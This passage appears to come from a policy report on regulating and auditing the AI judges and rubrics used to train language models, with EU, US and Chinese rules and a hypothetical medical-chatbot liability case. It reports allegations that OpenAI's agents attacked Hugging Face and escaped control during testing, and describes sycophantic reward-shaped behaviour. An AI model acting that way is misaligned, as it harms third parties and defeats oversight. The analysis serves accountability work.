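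The AI Office prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue" and keep its formal powers in reserve, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication. This approach may work well for graders, because an informal discussion is a good way to learn which ones exist. But a summary that a developer shares in such a discussion does not necessarily give officials anything they can check.

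Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Because the guidelines treat later versions as the same model, a developer might claim the extra time for an old model that it has retrained with new graders. Officials who want to examine graders should start with models that are clearly new.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. Before appointing an expert, it must consider their contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months, along with shared staff, owners and resources. The expert must also declare any interests. Uuk (2026) pointed out for the Future of Life Institute, in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, that the draft lacked this requirement. The final rule on past contracts is still weaker than the practice of the EU's medicines regulator, which considers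 its experts' industry employment over the previous three years.

Uuk also asked for a requirement to publish a summary of each evaluation, but the final regulation doesn't include it. An EU official could therefore examine an AI judge, find a serious fault and get it fixed without customers hearing about it. Confidentiality makes developers more willing to hand over rubrics, but it needn't cover a judge's error rate.

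Staffing may limit the AI Office more than the law does. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small, and cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit alone. A single training set can contain 155,000 criteria, so officials will need complaints or incidents to decide where to look. Companies that build products on a model can file complaints with the AI Office, and they may be the first to notice a pattern of missing warnings. But Uuk warns that they may keep quiet because their businesses depend on the developer they would be accusing.

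According to the Commission's guidelines, the code is a temporary measure until harmonised European standards exist, and developers who follow those standards will be legally presumed to comply. The standards could fix the main weakness in the documentation form by requiring the grader record described earlier, including the exact version of each judge and its test results. If they only repeat the form's 400-word entry, a developer could gain the presumption without identifying any of its judges.

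### The United States

No US law in force gives an AI regulator comparable power to demand a rubric. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law defines catastrophic risk by events such as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, so a faulty medical rubric would rarely qualify. Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish but must keep the unredacted version for five years.

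That last rule could help an investigator, but it preserves only what the developer wrote in its safety documents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Both laws focus on severe harm, so a grader is relevant mainly when it contributes to that harm.

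The federal government has more influence as a customer. A July 2025 executive order on "unbiased" AI directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. Sellers can show this by disclosing system prompts, specifications, evaluations or other documents. A rubric that rewards one political slant would be highly relevant evidence. But the order also directs agencies to avoid demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable, and a developer would surely put its rubrics in that category. An agency that wanted the rubrics would do best to require their disclosure in the contract before signing.

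Congress is considering broader powers. Three proposals were before it in early December 2026, and none is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in ways that matter for graders:

- **FRONTIER Act.** It would set no binding federal safety standards, so a developer would have no federal standard for its graders to meet.
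- **MONITOR Act.** It would require approval before the release of an advanced model. A regulator could refuse approval until it had seen how the developer scored the model in training, if the final text let it ask.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would be the likeliest to see a judge at work, though most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

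For an auditor, the important detail in all three is how they define what evaluators may see. The EU's experience suggests that Congress should explicitly name training graders, their instructions and their scores. Otherwise, American officials could have the same argument about whether a grader is part of a model.

### China

Article 19 of China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI requires companies under inspection to explain the source, scale and type of their training data, their annotation rules and how their algorithms work. They must also give inspectors the necessary technical and data support. Annotation rules ordinarily include the guidelines a contractor follows when comparing two answers. An AI judge's rubric serves the same purpose, so an inspector could reasonably demand it. The requirement to explain how the algorithms work could also cover the reward formula.

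The measures also require companies to write clear annotation rules, train their annotators and check samples of the work. The national standards on generative AI security that followed add detail, such as separating annotators from reviewers and safety annotation from usefulness annotation. Both separations would help an auditor find out who decided that an answer was good. However, these rules were designed for human annotators, and training a language model to be a judge is different from training a person.

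The Chinese standards mostly treat classifiers as filters that companies can use to check training data and generated text for prohibited content. The standards also set pass rates for the samples. A 98% pass rate means the classifier found 98% of the material acceptable. An inspector can't determine from this figure how many prohibited items the classifier missed, which corresponds to a judge's false-positive rate.

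These rules also serve political censorship, and much of what they count as unsafe is speech that other countries protect. An inspector with access to a rubric could make sure that the judge penalised criticism of the government. The part of Article 19 worth copying elsewhere is its short list of things a company must explain, with added limits on what officials may do with the answers.

### What each rule reaches

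| Jurisdiction | Instrument | What it reaches | Who sees it | Status and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Annex XI and the documentation form | A general account of training and its aims | The AI Office on request, and national authorities through it | Duty since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU | Code of practice reports | Training method, model specification, and any use of the model as a judge | The AI Office | Signatories commit to one before each release of an advanced model |
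| EU | Article 91 | Probably judge prompts, rubrics and scores | The AI Office | Formal power since 2 August 2026, with dialogue preferred first |
| EU | Article 92 and Regulation 2026/1755 | The model and source code; a separate judge is arguable | Officials and appointed experts | Detailed rules in force since 10 August 2026 |
| California | SB 53 | Safety frameworks and summaries of risk assessments, not graders as such | The public and state officials | In force since January 2026 |
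| New York | RAISE Act | Safety frameworks and incident reports | The public and a new state office | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| US federal government | Procurement rules | Documents that sellers agree to provide | The purchasing agency | Depends on each contract |
| US Congress | FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Evaluations of advanced models; access to graders would depend on the final text | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Not law |
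| China | Interim measures, Article 19 | Annotation rules and how algorithms work, arguably including rubrics | Government inspectors | In force since August 2023 |

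## Who is liable when a faulty grader causes harm

A patient hurt by a chatbot can sue, but can't use regulators' powers to demand documents. It is usually easier to prove that the chatbot's answer was dangerous than to prove which grader trained it to answer that way. The company that sold the chatbot is therefore the most likely to pay, even if someone else made the original mistake.

### One injury and four possible defendants

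In an invented case, a patient on warfarin has taken ibuprofen for a week and tells a clinic's chatbot that their stools have turned black. Black stools can be a sign of internal bleeding. The chatbot replies that iron tablets are a common cause and suggests mentioning it at the next appointment. The patient waits two days and goes to hospital as an emergency with a serious bleed.

The clinic bought the chatbot from a developer. The developer had trained it with a judge from another company and a rubric from a contractor, whose instructions were to favour answers that calm patients. This is how the judge scored two answers to a similar training question:

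| Criterion | Weight | Reassuring answer | Answer urging emergency care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calms the user | 4 | met | – |
| Answers the question directly | 3 | met | met |
| Sends urgent cases to emergency care | 2 | met (wrongly) | met |
| Stays under 100 words | 1 | met | met |
| Score | | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The rubric gives calming the user twice the weight of emergency care, and the AI judge wrongly accepts "mention it at your next appointment" as emergency advice.

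The patient could bring three kinds of claim in the United States, though the details vary by state. A negligence claim requires proof that the defendant owed the patient a duty of care and that its carelessness caused the injury. A design defect claim usually requires proof that the product was less safe than ordinary users expect, or that a feasible alternative design would have been safer. A failure-to-warn claim requires proof that the defendant knew or should have known of a danger, and that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury.

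| Defendant | Negligence | Design defect | Failure to warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's supplier | It sold the judge for medical grading without reasonable tests | The judge was a defective component of the chatbot | It knew the judge accepted vague advice and did not tell the developer |
| Contractor | The criteria fell below reasonable professional care | Unlikely to apply, because a rubric is probably a service or a text | The contractor knew the rubric was unsafe for urgent symptoms and did not tell the developer |
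| Developer | It trained or released the chatbot without reasonable checks | A different rubric and a corrected judge would have made the chatbot safer | It did not tell the clinic or patients that the chatbot could miss emergencies |
| Clinic | It let the chatbot handle urgent symptoms without supervision | Unlikely to apply, because clinics mainly provide care | It did not tell patients to call someone in an emergency |

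The clinic is the easiest defendant to sue for negligence, because it already owes its patients a duty of care. The contractor is probably the hardest, because someone in Katya's position, who didn't know whose model she was training or what it was for, could hardly have foreseen harm to this patient. She could also point to instructions that asked for calming answers.

The case against the judge's supplier depends on what it knew. The supplier has a good defence if it rented out a general-purpose model and prohibited medical use, but not if it advertised the model as a medical judge after finding in its own tests that the model accepted vague advice.

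### Whether the grader caused the answer

The supplier and the contractor could each argue that the chatbot would have learned the same habit without their mistake. On these scores, both would be right:

| Version | Reassuring answer | Answer urging emergency care | Training encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| As used | 1.0 | 0.6 | Reassurance |
| Judge corrected | 0.8 | 0.6 | Reassurance |
| Weights for calming and emergency care swapped | 1.0 | 0.8 | Reassurance |
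| Both changes | 0.6 | 0.8 | Emergency care |

Under the usual test of causation, a party is not liable if the injury would have happened without its fault, so both parties would be excused here. Many US courts make an exception when either of two causes would have been enough alone, as when two fires merge and destroy a house. The patient would have to persuade a court to apply that exception to training scores, and prove from the developer's records that there were two faults.

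Even then, one training score can't be traced to one answer. An expert could repeat part of the training with both faults corrected and compare how often the two models give dangerous reassurance. Suppose the original model gives it in 30% of similar conversations and the corrected one in 10%. The faults account for (30 − 10) ÷ 30, or about 67%, of the dangerous answers, so they more likely than not caused this one. If the corrected model still gave dangerous reassurance 18% of the time, the share would be only 40%, and the patient could lose the case against the supplier and the contractor even though their mistakes had hurt many people. US courts have reasoned similarly in toxic chemical cases, where some treat a doubling of risk as the threshold.

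The patient can avoid most of this by suing the developer over the chatbot itself. A design defect claim concerns the product, so the patient would have to show that the chatbot was unsafe but not explain why. The patient would still have to prove that a proper warning would have got them to hospital in time to prevent the harm. Evidence about the graders would then matter mainly to the developer, if it wanted to recover some of the damages from its suppliers.

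### The EU's new product liability rules

European law is about to make the patient's case easier still. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless. It expressly covers software, including AI systems that customers reach over the internet, and treats the developer as the manufacturer. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. (The original text said "after 9 December", which the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed to "after 8 December".)

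Older chatbots stay under the 1985 rules unless the developer substantially modifies them. Where safety legislation sets no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment, and either increases the risk or creates a new hazard. Retraining a chatbot with a judge that rewards reassurance could qualify, so the developer should record the release date of each retrained version.

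A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a disclaimer against relying on a chatbot for medical advice would not be enough. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, which matters for chatbots that flatter vulnerable people. Discrimination alone does not count as injury, so an AI judge that gave lower scores to answers to people who write in dialect would not by itself give those users a claim.

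The developer's best argument may be that the harm came from information, which is not a product under the directive. In *KRONE* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that printing wrong health advice about how long to leave grated horseradish on the skin did not make a newspaper a defective product. But unlike a newspaper column, which is the same for everyone, a chatbot's answer responds to one patient's symptoms, and under the directive software can cause damage "through its execution". I think the patient has the better argument, though no court has yet applied the new wording to a chatbot's answer.

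#### The supplier, the contractor and the clinic

The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the product's manufacturer, and the patient can claim the full amount from either. The directive defines a component as something "integrated into, or inter-connected with" a product. A training judge doesn't fit this definition well, because it doesn't run when the patient asks the chatbot a question. The patient could argue that the judge's preferences are now built into the chatbot, but that stretches the definition. This problem doesn't arise when the trained model is its own judge, as in *DeepSeek-V4*.

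Even if the judge were a component, its supplier would escape liability if it proved that the defect came from the chatbot's design or the developer's instructions. The rubric's weights would help prove this. A rubric is probably information, so the contractor would be even less likely to be liable.

The clinic could become liable as a manufacturer if it put its own name on the chatbot or substantially modified it. Otherwise, the patient would have to rely on national rules about medical negligence, which the directive leaves in place.

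#### Getting the evidence

Once the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must be able to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees a document. It can also require the developer to present complex evidence in an understandable form, which may mean compiling a new document. A patient could reasonably ask for a list of the graders used on health questions, their rubrics and test results, and a sample of their scores.

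If the developer refuses to comply, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective. A developer that had deleted its logs might avoid this presumption, because the duty covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so the patient has a reason to sue the AI judge's supplier as well.

A second presumption helps when the technology is too complex for the patient to prove the case even after disclosure. The patient then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works. A doctor's evidence about the delay and a set of similar dangerous answers might be enough. The developer can still rebut either presumption, for instance by showing that the patient would have bled just as badly with a proper warning.

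The developer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible, not by what the developer knew. Methods for testing AI judges and finding reward hacking have been published, so a developer that never looked for defects would struggle to use this defence.

A patient normally has three years to sue after learning about the injury, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation expires ten years after the product's release, or 25 years if the injury was slow to emerge. A developer should therefore keep a grader's records for at least ten years after the last release that depended on that grader.

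### Which countries are ready

EU countries have to put the directive into national law by 9 December, and many are late. In September, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three lawyers at Reed Smith, counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, according to an October press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria had not put a government bill before parliament by 4 December.

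The delays matter because a patient generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law implements it. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but an Austrian patient's case would be less certain than a German patient's.

The national laws also differ. Lanphear and colleagues report that Finland and Sweden propose to presume a defect when proof is difficult, without requiring "excessive" difficulty. Finland will also keep denying manufacturers the defence that a defect was undiscoverable. The directive allows Finland to deny that defence, but it isn't clear that it allows the lower threshold for the presumption. Reed Smith's lawyers, who write for companies that defend such claims, expect claimants to choose the most favourable country.

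The directive does little for a patient who has to prove negligence, which may be the only claim available against the judge's supplier. A separate AI Liability Directive would have eased the burden of proof in such cases, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the case for new rules. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Parliament is divided over bringing the withdrawn rules back.

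### What US courts and complaints have addressed

The leading American ruling concerns a chatbot's design and the company that supplied its technology. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to characters on the Character.AI app. The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to accept the mother's factual allegations as true and decide only whether they could support a claim.

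The judge let most of the case proceed. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that she treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. She also declined to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Court filings in January 2026 reported that the parties had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

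The distinction between design and expression would give the patient in the hypothetical case a good reason to cite the rubric in the complaint. The developer would describe the chatbot's reply as expression, but a rule that gave four points for calming the user and two for emergency care looks much more like a design choice.

The court in *Garcia* also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component manufacturer. The mother alleged that the underlying model was "invented and initially built at Google" and that Google helped to integrate its models into the app, according to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* on Eric Goldman's blog. This only slightly helps a claimant suing the supplier of an AI judge, because the model in *Garcia* generated the app's conversations, whereas a judge used in training never interacts with customers. A supplier that helped the developer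 build the judge into its training system would be more exposed to liability than one that only rented out a model.

The court's summary of the mother's allegations does not mention a reward signal or a grader. Its closest reference to training is the allegation that even characters customised by users depend mainly on the company's programming and training data.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued for design defect, failure to warn and negligence. They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to be agreeable and to foster dependence. In an amended complaint, they add that OpenAI weakened its rules on conversations about suicide, including in its Model Spec. OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed misuse of ChatGPT. The main allegations concern the product's features and specification and do not single out a grader.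 Plaintiffs in seven more suits filed that November also accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

In its account of the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI pointed to a reward signal based on users' ratings, which gives claimants something specific to plead. But that update can't have caused the death in *Raine*, because the teenager died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI finished releasing it. An earlier version might have had a similar fault, but proving that would require the history of the graders used to train it.

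California's lawsuit of November 2026 concerns a different kind of harm, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards while training and testing models it knew to be dangerous, misled the public about its monitoring, and gave investigators little information in response to subpoenas. The complaint's opening paragraphs base the case on poor containment and oversight and do not mention a reward or grader. The allegations are unproven. If the state wins on this theory, a developer could be liable for what happens during training, before it has sold anything.

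#### Attorneys general and Congress

In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general also called for audits in a letter to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. They asked the companies to let independent auditors test models before release and publish the results without the companies' approval. The letter was a request, but the attorneys general warned that some chatbots' conduct might already break state law. These audits would cover the models' outputs, not the graders.

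According to Transformer, the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That wording fits the attack on Hugging Face better than the patient's case, because a patient who asks the clinic's chatbot a question may count as a user rather than a third party. If so, the final text would have to cover users too in order to apply to the patient.

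### Whether an audit should reduce liability

Developers would have more reason to commission audits if passing one protected them in court. But an audit covers only a sample of graders at one time, and a patient's injury may result from a grader outside that sample. If passing gave developers full immunity, the patient could not recover damages from them even when the auditor had missed the faulty grader.

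EU countries could not grant that immunity for claims under the directive, which bars national laws and contracts from limiting a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. An audit could still help a developer show that the chatbot was safe, but it would be more useful in a negligence case, which depends on whether the developer took reasonable care.

A fair rule for American states would presume that a developer took reasonable care if an independent auditor had tested the version of the grader involved and the developer had fixed any serious faults. The developer would lose this presumption if it had hidden records or ignored a finding. The rule would not affect product liability claims. In the invented case, an audit would help the developer if it had measured how often the judge accepted vague emergency advice, but not if it had tested only the judge's grading of mathematics.

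Auditors need a different kind of protection. Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practices and the rules leave no gap in liability. Such a rule could stop a developer from suing an auditor for running an authorised test or reporting an unwelcome result, but it would not protect the developer from a claim by the patient.

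### Whether auditors should be liable

An auditor that can't be sued has less reason to be careful, especially if the developer pays it and chooses who does the next audit. Courts have sometimes held certifiers responsible to people who hadn't hired them. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a shopper who had slipped in new shoes sue the magazine that had given the shoes its seal of approval. In *Schmitt* (2017), a case about defective breast implants, the EU's Court of Justice left national law to decide when a patient could sue the body that had certified the manufacturer's quality system.

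AI auditors' potential liability is out of proportion to their fees. An audit with access to training logs might cost about $1 million, while hundreds of millions of people may use the model. Unlimited liability for ordinary mistakes would drive out non-profits and encourage the remaining firms to write vague reports that can't be proved wrong. American courts have long limited accountants' liability to third parties for similar reasons, though usually in cases about lost money, not physical injury.

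A reasonable compromise would make auditors fully liable for false statements they made knowingly or recklessly, and cap their liability for carelessness at a multiple of the fee. If the cap were ten times the fee, an auditor paid $1 million would owe at most $10 million for carelessness, a risk an insurer could price. The patient could still recover the rest from the developer. The audit report would have to list the graders and versions tested, so that a court could tell whether the auditor tested a grader carelessly or never agreed to test it.

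Insurers could also put pressure on developers. An insurer covering a medical chatbot could ask for the judge's false-positive rate on missing warnings and charge more if the developer had never measured it. But an insurer that excludes AI harms from its policies has no reason to ask. Brundage and colleagues want governments to rule quickly on insurers' pending requests for such exclusions, and to require developers that sell to the state to carry explicit AI cover. Two of the paper's contributors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in that requirement.

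### Whether written records discourage testing

A developer's lawyers may worry that a test will produce evidence against their client. If the developer in the invented case had measured the judge's errors and released the chatbot anyway, the patient could use the test report to prove that the developer knew of the danger, which could also expose it to punitive damages in the United States. The worry is realistic, since California's complaint cites OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

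The same complaint also criticizes OpenAI for withholding details of those incidents, so disclosing little didn't protect the company either. Not knowing about a fault is an even weaker defence under the EU directive, because liability doesn't depend on what the developer knew. In an American negligence case, the patient can argue that a reasonable developer would have run the test. A written record is therefore most damaging to a developer that finds a fault and does nothing about it.

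Developers may respond by having lawyers commission the tests and then claiming legal privilege, which the EU directive protects. That would keep some results from patients and possibly from auditors. An audit contract should require the developer to keep its routine grader tests outside any privileged investigation, but still let it get confidential legal advice about the results.

The law can also make fixing a fault less risky. Under the directive, releasing an update does not by itself show that the previous version was defective. US federal courts similarly don't allow evidence of a later repair to prove negligence or a defect, although they may admit it for other purposes. Neither rule shields the test that prompted the repair. The rules also don't address developers that delete their training logs before anyone sues. Those developers may end up better off than ones that kept their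 logs. Legislators could remove that advantage by requiring developers to keep grader records for as long as patients can sue, and by having courts presume a defect when the records are missing.
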